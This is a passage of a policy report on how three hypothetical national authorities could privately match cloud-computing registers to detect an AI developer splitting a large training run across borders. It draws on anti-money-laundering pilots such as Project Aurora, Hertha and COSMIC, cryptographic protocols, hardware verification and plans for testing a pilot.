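Aurora's simulated data were unusually convenient. Every field was complete, all institutions used the same format, and the team knew exactly which accounts belonged to launderers. The team also assumed that criminals would not change their methods between training and testing. However, it used the models in their general form without tuning them, so careful engineering might have improved the results, probably more for some models than for others.

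The team first tried to encrypt all the payment data homomorphically and analyse it in a central pool. Although the dataset was much smaller than a real payment network's, the encrypted data became too large to handle even on distributed machines with up to 70 GB of memory. The team therefore encrypted only the identifiers and relied on noise to protect the rest.

Project Aurora did not test PSI, MPC or zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It is therefore poor evidence for or against the protocols that A, B and C would most likely use to match their registers. The Innovation Hub calls for long real-world pilots alongside existing checks.

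### The second phase

Those pilots are part of the plan for phase 2. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* web page, last updated on 7 July 2025, announces a series of real-world trials that could lead to a larger pilot. The Hub invited organisations to submit case studies between 7 July and 18 August 2025, and planned to discuss a selection at a workshop in Stockholm on 7 and 8 October. Its *Open call* prioritises five technologies, including MPC and zero-knowledge proofs, which phase 1 left out.

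At the end of August 2026, the project page still described Aurora as ongoing and listed no phase 2 results. Web searches found none either, but they did not cover news archives. *Project Aurora's Vision for the Future of Financial Crime Prevention* (Maclean, 2025) lists regulatory constraints and invented identities among the hurdles.

The payments network Swift went further by running cross-border experiments with 13 real institutions, according to FF News' *Swift AI Innovation Creates Blueprint for Banks to Stop Fraud Faster*. In one experiment, the institutions used PETs to check intelligence about suspicious accounts in real time. This is closer to checking whether institutions share a customer than to learning a pattern.

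### Project Hertha

A second BIS project gives a fairer estimate of what a wider view adds, because it used equivalent machine-learning models on both sides of the comparison. *Project Hertha*, run jointly by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, examined whether a payment system's operator could help banks spot criminal accounts. The operator sees payments between all banks but knows little about the people making them, whereas a bank knows its own customers well but not what happens to their money elsewhere.

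In Hertha, the operator worked with only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the two accounts. Hertha used neither federated learning nor computation on encrypted data. The operator gave accounts risk scores, and each bank could feed its own customers' scores into its own model. Banks would later report which suspicions had proved correct so the operator could retrain its model.

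The simulated data set was much larger than Aurora's, with 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks and 308 million payments over a year. AI models generated it from anonymised British bank data. The team added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, which involved one per cent of the accounts. It trained the detection models on seven types using the first nine months of data and tested them on the last three months. It kept the other three types out of the training data to imitate new criminal methods.

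| Illicit accounts found by Hertha's models | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks with the system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The scores helped banks find 12 per cent more illicit accounts overall, a gain of five percentage points, and 26 per cent more for new types of scheme. The BIS Innovation Hub calls the overall improvement material but small. The wider view helped most with schemes that ran through many accounts at different banks, and it doubled the accuracy for some of these. Banks did worse than before if they relied only on the operator's scores.

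Every model in the table flagged the riskiest one per cent of accounts. Since one per cent of all accounts were illicit, the share of flags that were correct should be about the same as the share of illicit accounts found. Even with the operator's help, then, roughly half the flagged customers were innocent. When the operator flagged just the 500 riskiest accounts, only five per cent were false alarms, but it missed most of the criminals.

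Training on labelled past cases made by far the largest difference. A model that looked for unusual accounts without such training found six per cent of the illicit ones, and between 92 and 95 per cent of its alarms were false. The operator's trained model found 39 per cent. Trained models were also much better at recognising the three types of scheme they had never seen, with 31 per cent against five. Newer deep-learning models did better still on these schemes, though the Innovation Hub warns that their decisions are harder to explain to investigators.

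### What carries over to cloud computing

The invented authorities' position is much like Aurora's hybrid arrangement. Each already holds its own country's records and could train a model with the others without sending any records abroad. In Aurora, the hybrid found almost as many launderers as pooling data across borders did, which seems encouraging.

But that figure counts individual launderers, many of whom behave oddly on their own. An account that receives money and sends nearly all of it on within hours looks suspicious even to a bank that cannot see where the money came from. The developer's three companies each rent a large cluster for 90 days, as an honest AI firm might, and only the connection between them is unusual. A federated model scores each company separately, so it would have to flag all of them or none. Aurora's most relevant result for this problem is that the hybrid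 could not show networks beyond a country's borders.

Another difficulty is that hidden joint training is rare. In Hertha, one account in 100 was illicit. If the three companies are the only hidden joint training in the registers, they make up three records in 88,000. Hertha's best combination found half the illicit accounts and wrongly flagged about 0.5 per cent of all accounts. A model that did as well on the registers would flag one or two of the three companies, along with about 450 innocent customers. Restricting the search to the 180 records above 10²⁵ FLOP would reduce the false alarms to about one, but an official can read that many records without a model.

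A model also needs examples to learn from, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a developer hiding a large training run in this way. Hertha's results suggest that searching unlabelled data for anything unusual would mostly produce false alarms. Cloud customers are probably more varied than bank customers, since a film studio or a weather service can also rent thousands of chips for a few weeks.

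The authorities could make their own examples, as both BIS projects did. They could rent small clusters in all three countries, train a model across them, and record the bills, power use and traffic. Unlike a simulation, this would produce real measurements with a known answer. But the runs would be far smaller than those regulators worry about, and would reflect the authorities' own ideas about how to hide a training run. In Hertha, the banks' detection rate fell from 52 to 33 per cent on new schemes, even though the same team had designed both the old and new schemes.

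Federated learning looks more promising for recognising whether a cluster is training a large model. Many customers train models openly, so providers have plenty of examples, and a single provider already collects much of the evidence, such as measurements of power use. Kelly and Saade similarly propose that American providers look for abnormal accounts together. Each authority could use a jointly trained model to identify which of its large customers are probably training AI models and which are rendering films or forecasting the weather. The authorities would then have fewer customers to investigate for shared owners, payers or staff.

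## Guarding against false inputs, dishonest parties and compromised machines

If an authority enters false records into a matching protocol, the answer will be wrong even if every computer works perfectly. The hypothetical developer has used 40, 35 and 30 units of 10²⁴ FLOP in A, B and C, for a total of 105. If C enters 20 instead of 30, the total falls to 95, the threshold test comes back negative, and A and B have no reason to suspect anything. C could also enter 24, a less noticeable change that would still bring the total down to 99.

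Malicious security does not protect against dishonest inputs, as Koster, Falzon and Markatou (2025) point out in *Bandwidth Efficient Partial Authorized PSI*. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) gives the example of a service that checks whether someone's password has leaked. A dishonest server could run PSI correctly on a list it has altered so that nothing matches.

### Three kinds of false register

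A dishonest authority could:

- leave out a customer, perhaps to protect a favoured developer;
- invent entries to find out who is in another country's register;
- keep a customer but understate its computing, as C did above.

| Remedy | Detects omission? | Detects invention? | Detects understatement? | Whom the others must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider signs each record | No | Yes | Yes | The provider |
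| Provider signs its whole customer list | Yes | Yes | Yes | The provider |
| Authority commits to its register before the match | Only later changes | Only later changes | Only later changes | The authority, when it draws up the register |
| PSI accepts only certified names | No | Yes | No | Whoever certifies the names |
| Proof that the records add up to a signed total | Yes, unless the authority moves the hours to another customer | Not if the entry has no usage | Yes, with the same exception | Whoever signs the total |
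| Inspectors trace random chips to records | Probably | No | Probably | The inspectors and their instruments |

### Records signed by providers

A provider can sign a record by using a private key to calculate a code from its contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code against the record. If C changes 30 to 20, the check fails, and C cannot produce a valid code for a company it has made up.

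A and B cannot check the signatures directly, because that would mean reading C's records. C can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid signature on a record without revealing the record. Frigo and shelat (2024), both at Google, can generate such a proof for ECDSA, a common type of signature, in 60 milliseconds. A proof for a complete digital identity document takes 1.2 seconds on a mobile device. At 60 milliseconds each, C would need eight minutes for its 8,000 records and A would need 50 minutes for its 50,000. At 1.2 seconds each, A would need almost 17 hours. The time for a cloud record is probably between these two figures, because C would also have to prove that the signed name and figure are the ones it entered in the match.

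All of this relies on the provider. C could order a domestic provider to sign a figure of 20, or it might own the provider. A and B may trust the signature more if a company from A hosts the developer in C, but C may then worry about what A can make that company sign.

A signature on each record also cannot reveal a record that is missing. The provider should therefore sign its whole customer list as well.

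### Fixing the register in advance

A commitment is a short fingerprint of a large set of data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the owner cannot change the data after committing to it, but can reveal chosen parts and prove that they match the fingerprint.

C can commit to its records with a Merkle tree. It hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. For 8,000 records this takes 13 rounds of pairing, because 2¹³ = 8,192. To open one record, C sends it with 13 other hashes (416 bytes), and A recalculates the path to the final hash. C has to mix a secret random number into each record before hashing it, or A could guess company names and test them.

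If a provider signs the final hash for its customer list, C cannot drop a customer without changing that hash. C must then prove that it entered every record on the list.

A commitment that C makes on its own is much weaker, because C may have falsified the register beforehand. But it still stops C from changing its entries after learning which customers interest A and B. It also preserves evidence, so if a whistleblower produces the developer's invoices two years later, C cannot claim that its register contained the right figure all along.

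Engineers also have to tie the commitment to the data that enter the computation, because C could publish the hash of an honest register and then enter a doctored one. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) deals with this problem for inputs such as approved AI models. In its design, the program that splits the data into shares also hashes exactly the bytes it splits, because a hash declared by the host is not enough.

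### Admitting only certified names

In authorised PSI, a judge approves the entries before the match. This stops A from submitting a target along with 9,999 invented names, because the judge would reject the invented ones. According to *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025), authorised PSI originally checked only one party's entries, whereas authenticated PSI checks every participant's. Rival states need authenticated PSI, since each could probe the others.

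States may not want to show a judge their customer lists, so Falzon and Markatou proposed a version in which the judge does not see the whole list. Koster, Falzon and Markatou have since developed a more efficient protocol. For lists of about a million entries, it sends about 21 times less data than the earlier version and runs about six times faster on a local network.

Partial inspection works well against crude attacks. If the judge inspects one per cent of A's entries at random, an attack with 9,999 invented names is almost certain to fail. But if A adds the names of 30 real firms it is investigating to its genuine register of 50,000, the judge will miss all 30 about 74 per cent of the time.

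Koster and colleagues also calculate how large a payout for detected cheating must be to make honesty the best strategy for a rational party. In a simple case, if those 30 names are worth $1 million to A and A has a 26 per cent chance of being caught, a payout of about $4 million cancels the expected gain. This deterrent seems better suited to companies than to states, which can refuse to pay and may value intelligence in ways money doesn't capture.

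### Proving that the figures add up

Financial companies have a related problem when they want to prove how much they owe their customers without publishing each balance. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (2026) combines a sum proof, which shows that the hidden balances add up to the total the company has committed to, with a range proof, which rules out numerical overflows. A cloud provider could use the same method to prove that its customers' hidden figures add up to all the computing it sold.

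The range proof matters because computers calculate modulo some number, so a large figure can act as a negative one. Suppose C enters the developer's signed 30 units but adds a second record of 990 units for the same developer. Modulo 1,000, 990 counts as −10, so the total of 40 + 35 + 30 + 990 = 1,095 becomes 95 instead of 105. A range proof splits a figure into binary digits and shows that each one is 0 or 1. If the rules allow seven digits, enough for figures up to 127, C cannot enter 990, which needs ten.

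Bank customers want their balances to appear in the total, so they have a reason to check, but a developer avoiding a threshold would be glad if C left it out. C can also reassign ten of the developer's units to a film studio in its records, which keeps the total correct. To detect that, the other authorities need evidence of who used the chips.

### Proving the training itself

In principle, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show which computation its chips carried out, but generating such proofs still takes too long to be practical for large models. Xia and colleagues report that proving one forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters, in which the model processes a text of 2,048 tokens without learning from it, takes close to 15 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters,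 about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving the invented developer's 90-day run would take about 250 years on the same hardware. Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds.

This overhead is shrinking, at least for running trained models. Xia and colleagues list a company's claim of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on one H100, made in a blog post that has not been peer reviewed. The 15-minute proof works out at fewer than three tokens a second for a smaller model, though on an older chip and under different conditions.

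Checking the finished model instead of its training takes less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. With texts of 512 tokens, proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second.

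This shows what a model can do, but not how many FLOP went into it, so A and B could not use it to check C's figure. The authorities should still copy the order of its steps, and commit to their registers before anyone chooses which records to inspect.

### Checking meters and chips

Evidence from the hardware does not depend on what C writes in its register. In a July 2025 working paper, published before formal peer review, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

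Power sensors could expose C's false figure. If C reports 20 units for the developer instead of 30, it hides 6,000 of the developer's 18,000 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the hidden chips could use up to about 4 megawatts. A meter on the developer's cluster could detect that much power, but it might go unnoticed in a reading for C's whole data-centre industry. Baker and colleagues expect that precise measurements could require a sensor for every AI chip, though one per server rack might be enough if states accept larger errors.

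A power reading does not identify the customer, so C could still credit the hours to someone else. Trusted computers could test C's claim by re-running random segments of the work the customer supposedly did. Chips could also sign certificates of the code and data they used. These certificates would be the most precise evidence, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips are robust enough. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

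A and B could start with spot checks that need no new devices. Inspectors should pick chips at random in the data centres and ask C for the record that accounts for each one, because if they start with C's records and compare them with invoices, they will never find a customer that C has left out. If C has 200,000 chips and hides 6,000 of them, a sample of 100 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one hidden chip. The inspectors would still need C's permission to enter and a way to test C's answers, such as interviews with the engineers who run the cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting these interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions.

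### What malicious security adds

Malicious security protects the calculation once the authorities have entered their figures, keeping the result correct even if some participants break the rules. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) lists three properties that any MPC protocol should have: the inputs stay private, the result is correct, and each participant chooses its input independently of the others. Independence prevents C from looking at the other figures and then choosing one that brings the total to exactly 99.

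*Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (2024) describes how SPDZ, a well-known MPC framework, does this with authenticated shares. The nodes hold shares of each number and of a tag, which is the number multiplied by a secret key that no node knows. Suppose the key is 7 and C's figure is 30, so the tag is 210. A node that secretly lowers the figure by 10 must also lower the tag by 70. Without the key it has to guess, and real systems use keys so large that it will almost never guess correctly. But if C enters a false figure of 20 at the start, the protocol gives it a tag of 140, and every later check succeeds.

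### Collusion and broken-off runs

Colluding participants can recover a private figure if they hold enough of its shares, so it matters who hosts the nodes. *Private Set Intersection and other Set Operations in the Third Party Setting* (2025) presents several protocols in which an outside receiver with no data of its own learns only the intersection. Some of them are secure no matter how many parties collude.

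No protocol prevents states from agreeing on false inputs. If B and C each deduct three units from the developer's figure, the total falls to 99, and neither has misstated its figure by more than a tenth. They could blame the conversion from chip-hours, since assuming 31 per cent utilisation instead of 34 would have the same effect. The authorities can prevent manipulation of the conversion by entering signed chip-hours and having the nodes apply one agreed rate.

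A participant can also stop as soon as it has the answer, before the others do. If the answer is a list of shared customers, sending the entries in small batches limits how much one side can gain, but a yes-or-no answer can't be split. If A, B and C use a dishonest-majority protocol, they have to deter early stopping by agreement. They could treat an authority that disconnects at the last step as having failed to make its declaration, and require it to repeat the run with the register it had already committed to. Some protocols for three or more parties identify who broke off the run, but with only two parties, each can blame the other or the network.

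An outside receiver could also collect the result and release it to everyone at the same time. The states would then have to trust the receiver not to favour one of them.

### Whose software runs

If A supplies the matching software, the program could copy B's register or choose weak secret numbers. Weak numbers are hard to notice because the matches are still correct. In 2006, a change to Debian Linux's version of the OpenSSL encryption software limited it to about 32,000 different keys of each type. The code was public, but the error went unnoticed for almost two years. If A's secret exponent were one of so few possibilities, B could find it in a few seconds by trying them all.

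An independent audit of the source code reduces this risk, but computers run a compiled version, and the supplier could compile something other than what the auditors read. Reproducible builds solve that problem by ensuring that everyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. The developers fix the compiler version and settings and remove anything that varies, such as dates. A, B and C can then each compile the source themselves and compare hashes.

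Matching hashes show that the program comes from the source code, but the source code may still contain errors. A compiler can also insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source, as Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed in 1984. Building the software with several unrelated compilers makes such an attack much harder to hide.

For the Diffie-Hellman protocol, A and B can each write their own short program from a public specification, so neither runs the other's code. MPC software is much larger, so a joint open-source project seems more realistic. Open-source code may also get better scrutiny. One expert told Baker and colleagues that one hardware security laboratory does about 90 per cent of its attack testing on open-source systems because they are easier to study.

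### Computing inside a protected processor

With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the authorities can avoid most of the cryptography and send their registers to one protected machine. Remote attestation tells them what the machine is running:

1. Each authority compiles the agreed program and notes its hash.
2. The machine loads the program. Its processor hashes what it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the chip maker vouches for.
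3. Each authority checks the signature and compares the hash with its own.
4. If they agree, it sends its register, encrypted so that only this program can read it.
5. The program decrypts the registers, compares them and releases only the agreed output.

The advantage is speed, because the program works on readable records. It could match all 88,000 records and add up the figures in under a second. It could also check all 1.5 billion pairs of records from A and B for similar spellings. At 100 nanoseconds a pair, this would take two and a half minutes, so the authorities would not need fuzzy PSI.

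In return, TEE users have to trust more people. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the TEE in AMD's server processors, lists what they rely on: AMD and its firmware, several cryptographic methods, and a host who will not physically attack the machine. Attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but it doesn't prove that the code is correct or that the customer records are accurate.

The main difficulty between rival states is trusting the chip maker. If the chip maker is in A, A's government might force it to vouch for a machine that secretly copies B's register. Baker and colleagues name untrusted designers and manufacturers as a particular problem for verification between the United States and China. They also cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's TEE technologies in 2024. Existing TEEs have worked well enough for a pilot in which the UK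 AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Those participants had far less reason to attack each other than rival states would.

It also matters who hosts the TEE. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that TEE designers should stop leaving physical access for others to deal with. Physical attacks published in 2025 imply that anyone who can attach equipment to the machine may be able to read its secrets, so *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers tightly guarded data centres safer. B should therefore not send its register to a TEE in a building that A guards.

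States could still use TEEs as a second layer of protection. If they split the registers into shares and process them on two nodes, one with an American chip and one with a Chinese chip, an attacker has to break both chips. Baker and colleagues count Huawei among the companies that have built or announced the necessary features. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* presents another design, Argos, which combines homomorphic encryption with attested hardware. The client's list stays encrypted while the hardware shows that the server followed the agreed steps. An attacker who broke the chip could falsify the answer but should not be able to read the client's list.

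The states could also build the matching machine from a design that both sides have examined. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open-source designs for monitoring devices, with scans of the finished hardware and closer examination of random samples. But checking that a scanned chip matches its published design is an unsolved research problem, so this is not an option for a first trial.

### Traffic that a quantum computer could read later

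If B stores A's masked list from a Diffie-Hellman run, a future quantum computer could calculate A's exponent from just one entry seen both before and after A masked it, and so expose the whole list. Every full run gives B such pairs, because B sends its own masked entries to A and gets them back with A's mask added.

An eavesdropper could do much the same without knowing any customers. In the toy example modulo 23, A sends 8 and B returns 16. Since 8⁵ leaves a remainder of 16, the eavesdropper learns that B's exponent is 5. They can then undo this exponent to turn B's masked entry 13 back into 3, one of B's customers. A quantum computer would make the same calculation feasible in a real group.

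The authorities can keep outsiders from recording usable traffic by encrypting the connection with a quantum-resistant method, such as the one the American standards agency NIST adopted in 2024. This does not protect against B, because B takes part in the run. Using new exponents each quarter does not help either, because B can save one pair from every run.

Protocols based on oblivious transfer are easier to repair, since only their few initial transfers use arithmetic vulnerable to quantum attacks. EthSystems' *Private Set Intersection (OPRF-based)*, a guide for practitioners, recommends replacing those transfers with versions based on lattices or error-correcting codes, which should resist such attacks, and leaving the rest unchanged. The added overhead should hardly depend on the length of the lists.

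Other protocols use lattices for the masking itself. *Leap* (Heimberger, Kales and colleagues, 2025) matched 16 million entries against 32,000 in two minutes, and the part that requires both sides to be online took less than one minute. A and B have far fewer entries, so quantum resistance would probably add no more than a few minutes a quarter. B could start recording at the first match, so A should insist on a quantum-resistant protocol from the beginning. Providers can take longer to replace their signatures, because a signature forged by a future quantum computer cannot change a match that the authorities have already completed.

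## Testing the system and acting on a match

Financial authorities have studied PETs for at least five years, but most still do not use them when they exchange information about real customers. Their experience suggests that A, B and C should find out what the law allows before writing software, and test the system on invented records before entering real ones.

### What FATF found between 2021 and 2026

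FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has published three reports on the subject. In a 2021 stocktake based on a questionnaire, expert consultations and case studies, FATF concluded that PETs were a promising way to protect information in specific cases. *Partnering in the Fight Against Financial Crime* (2022) noted that institutions had not yet adopted PETs at scale, and advised companies to consider them "where they are fit for purpose". FATF expected pilots to provide more figures on whether sharing information makes the fight against financial crime more effective.

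Four years later, FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026) looked mainly at public-private partnerships, standing arrangements through which authorities and companies exchange information. It drew on a September 2025 survey, which 78 delegations answered on behalf of 55 jurisdictions and the European Commission. FATF considers this sample sufficiently representative, but its global network has more than 200 members. The United States, Canada, France and Germany are not listed as respondents, although the report describes schemes in all four.

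Most jurisdictions do not yet use PETs in operational partnerships, which exchange information on particular cases or customers. They cited high cost, a lack of technical skills, few vendors, legal uncertainty, and doubts about whether PETs are fast and accurate enough. Yet FATF describes federated learning, MPC and HE as "increasingly used". Both can be true, because use can grow from a very low level, and the growth may be mostly in exchanges between banks. But FATF does not count the users, so it is impossible to tell how fast the number is rising.

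FATF also uses the term loosely. It singles out five countries for their secure analysis environments, encrypted channels and pseudonyms, but an encrypted channel only protects data in transit to a recipient who can read them. It describes only one PET at length, a Mexican platform on which banks exchange hashes of flagged clients' details through a central node. FATF does not mention a secret key. Without one, the node's operator could mount a dictionary attack on the hashes.

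FATF found four obstacles to using PETs across borders: immature or incompatible technology, limits on the analysis they allow, cost for smaller partners, and disagreement over whether masked data still count as personal data. This disagreement could stop A and B before their first run if B's law treats a masked customer list as personal data and A's does not.

Partners that use a PET still need a legal basis for sharing data. About 41 per cent of respondents said that legal rules affect how much detail they can share, while 28 per cent mentioned technical limitations. A faster protocol would not help partners that are not allowed to exchange customer data.

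Even when the law permits companies to share information, they may not do so. A 2017 British law lets banks voluntarily share suspicions of money laundering, but they used it only six times in 2020 and 2021 and have not used it since.

### COSMIC and Transaction Monitoring Netherlands

Singapore changed the law instead of hiding the data. In May 2023, its parliament authorised the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, to set up and own a platform for sharing customer information, according to Central Banking's *MAS launches AML data-sharing platform*. MAS launched the platform, COSMIC, with six large banks on 1 April 2024.

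A bank can use COSMIC to tell other banks on the platform about a customer who shows warning signs of one of three risks: misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, or financing weapons of mass destruction. Those banks can read what it sends, and MAS can see everything on the platform. Customers' protection comes from the law, which determines when and how banks may share information. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023* mentions legal and operational safeguards for confidentiality and the interests of legitimate customers.

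In COSMIC's first year, sharing led banks to close over 1,150 suspicious accounts and uncovered two suspicious networks (Sun, 2026, *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*). The closures show that banks acted on the information, but not how many of the customers had done anything wrong. Singapore also told FATF it was concerned that risky customers could move to banks outside the scheme.

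FATF nevertheless recommended expanding COSMIC. In August 2026, Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* reported that MAS plans to add more banks and cover more types of crime within two years.

In a more ambitious project, five Dutch banks founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020 to look for unusual payment patterns that no single bank could spot. The banks together handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. ACAMS's *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (2020) reported that TMNL would start with corporate clients.

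When the banks signed the agreement, they were still waiting for a change in Dutch law that would allow joint monitoring (Ropes & Gray, *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*, 2020). TMNL was still opening up to more banks in November 2023 (AML Intelligence, 2023). Three months later, a Dutch newspaper revealed that its set-up conflicted with a planned EU regulation (Mondaq, *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*). The banks decided in July 2024 to wind TMNL down because of this conflict (O'Donoghue, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*, 2024). The Dutch financial intelligence unit called the decision premature.

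Web searches found no published figures on the crimes TMNL detected, and no sign that the banks have revived it. Article 75 of the EU regulation still allows some information-sharing partnerships, if supervisors check them beforehand and the members assess the effect on data protection. Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) counts TMNL as a failure but predicts that the new rules will leave more room for sharing.

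Germany's SafeAML may be an early example of a system that will fit. Since April 2025, a trustee owned by the state of Hesse has passed requests for information between banks without having access to their transaction data. Only three banks have joined so far.

COSMIC and TMNL differed in the customers they covered as well as in their legal basis. COSMIC handles a small number of customers whom a bank already suspects, whereas TMNL set out to screen payments by customers whom nobody suspected, which is much harder to justify under data protection law. A fairer comparison for COSMIC is another Dutch partnership, a task force on terrorist financing whose members include four of TMNL's five founders. Dutch police law explicitly allows the authorities to give these banks the names of suspects, and the task force has been permanent since 2019.

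Matching the full registers of A, B and C would be more like TMNL, since nearly all the entries concern customers under no suspicion. Matching only customers above 10²⁵ FLOP would be easier to defend. In either case, each country needs a law that lets its authority use the register in a match and specifies what officials may do with the result.

### Questions to settle before the first run

In its Project Aurora report, the BIS Innovation Hub published a list of questions for anyone planning a trial with real data. Several are awkward enough that officials may be tempted to postpone them:

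- What counts as success, and who collects the figures?
- Who is responsible for the accuracy of the data, and how can anyone correct data that nobody is allowed to read?
- What records will explain a decision based on protected data?
- Who is liable for damage if the information is wrong?
- Who will own and pay for the system after the pilot, and how can a participant leave?

A, B and C should write down their answers before the pilot starts, because once it has cost money, almost any result can look like progress. A suitable aim would be to find developers whose combined computing reaches 10²⁶ FLOP without revealing any other customer.

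FATF found that partnerships struggle to measure their results, and its own report includes an example. It says that an Austrian working group almost doubled its results in six months, but gives figures of 117 freezing orders and €186 million in confiscation orders for 2025, against 181 freezing orders and €18.2 million by June 2026. Freezing orders rose by 55 per cent while the value of confiscation orders fell by 90 per cent, although one of the amounts may have a misplaced decimal point. FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) likewise criticises a lack of clearly documented performance indicators, in a system it otherwise praises for its coordination.

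### Invented registers with a known answer

The pilot should begin with synthetic registers as large as the real ones. An independent team would create them, plant customers that the system should or should not match, and keep the correct matches secret until the authorities have submitted their results. The team should not know the match keys, or it may unconsciously plant only the kinds of errors the keys can handle.

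| Planted in the test registers (invented example) | Number | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Same company with identical identifiers in A and B | 100 | Match |
| Same company with a different spelling or a missing number | 200 | Match |
| Two subsidiaries of one parent company | 100 | Match, if the authorities match by group |
| Different companies with similar names or the same address | 300 | No match |
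| Customers in all three countries with a total of 100 units | 50 | Over the threshold |
| Customers in all three countries with a total of 99 units | 50 | Under the threshold |

The test has 400 true matches between A and B instead of the 120 in the earlier example because a larger number gives a more precise result. If the system finds 360 of the 400, its success rate is 90 per cent, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. With 120 matches, the margin would be about five points.

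The authorities should also check the results for each group separately. A total of 360 could mean that the system found every company in the first two groups but only 60 of the 100 pairs of subsidiaries. It would then be finding careless customers but missing many of those who hide.

The test uses the 300 similar companies to check for false matches. If the system makes no false matches among them, the true error rate for such pairs is probably below one per cent. The authorities should still count the false matches among all the other pairs.

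The last two groups test the arithmetic. The system should reveal a developer with 100 units but not one with 99. If it gets these wrong, the likely causes are a rounding error or different conversion rates from chip-hours to FLOP, and engineers can fix both.

### Hiring someone to cheat

Next, the authorities should hire specialists to play a dishonest A. The testers would get A's software, register and normal query allowance, and would try to find out who B's customers are. They should enter invented names, change A's figures between runs, send malformed messages and disconnect halfway. B's staff should know that a test is coming but not when, so the test also shows whether they notice an attack.

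Organisers can measure leakage with a guessing game. They choose 1,000 companies, put 500 of them in B's test register, and keep the companies' computing use low enough that an honest run would not name them. Two teams then guess which companies are in the register. One team sees everything A's computer receives, while the other can enter the same data but sees only the output that officials approved.

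A team that learns nothing will get about 500 right, usually between 470 and 530. If the team with full access gets 600 right and the other team gets 500, the protocol or software is leaking something officials did not approve, because a gap of more than about 45 is unlikely to be luck. If both teams get 600, either the approved output reveals too much or the checks on A's inputs are too weak.

A good result shows only that these particular testers failed to break the system. The authorities would still need a security proof for the protocol and an independent review of the code.

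### A small run on real records

Tests on invented records cannot show how poor the quality of the real ones is. Singapore has tested a system for spotting risky accounts on historical transactions from five banks, with account information hashed and access restricted to authorised staff, according to GRC Report's *FATF Praises Singapore's Financial Crime Framework as City-State Expands AI-Driven AML Defenses*. A and B could similarly start with records that are two or three years old, which would do less harm if they leaked. A might enter 2,000 records and B 1,500, with only a few named officials on each side allowed to see the output.

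Nobody knows the true number of matches in real data, but the authorities can estimate it by matching in two different ways. Suppose matching on company names and registration numbers finds 24 shared customers, matching on owners and bank accounts finds 20, and staff have checked them all. If 16 customers appear in both results, the second method found two-thirds of the 24 that the first method found. If it also found two-thirds of all shared customers, the true number is 20 ÷ ⅔ = 30. The two methods together found 24 + 20 − 16 = 28, so they probably missed about two.

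This calculation assumes that a customer who escapes one method is no more likely to escape the other. A developer that uses separate companies, owners and accounts would escape both, so the real number of missed matches is probably higher. The estimate is also rough because there are so few matches, but it would be good enough for the authorities to notice if they were missing half of their shared customers.

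### When to stop

The limits in the following table are suggestions, because no published standard exists for matching cloud records. The authorities could choose other limits, as long as they do so before the first run.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Result that should stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Missed matches | Compare the output with the planted matches | Over a quarter missed after two rounds of repairs |
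| False matches | Compare with the planted matches, then check real ones by hand | Over half of reported matches wrong after two rounds of repairs |
| Leakage | Hostile testers and the guessing game | Testers learn names or amounts outside the approved output, and engineers cannot prevent it |
| Time | Count from the decision to run a match to a confirmed answer | A quarterly match takes longer than a quarter |
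| Cost | Divide the total by the number of useful matches | Ordinary requests would produce the same information for less |

The time should include legal checks and restarts, which slowed the Estonian student study.

The cost should include staff, lawyers and audits. If the system costs $3 million a year and leads to four useful discoveries, each discovery costs $750,000. The authorities should compare this with simply asking each other about their largest customers, though such questions reveal whom they are interested in. C has only 8,000 records but might have to run the same kind of node as A, so splitting the cost equally could lead C to withdraw.

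Some reasons to stop the project do not depend on measurements. If a country's law does not allow its officials to act on a match, the project has no purpose there. If an authority refuses any independent check of its register, the other authorities cannot rely on an answer that a customer is below the threshold. The authorities should also give the power to stop the project to someone who does not run it. TMNL was still recruiting banks a few months before its founders gave up, so growth does not prove that a scheme is legally sound.

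### Confirming a match

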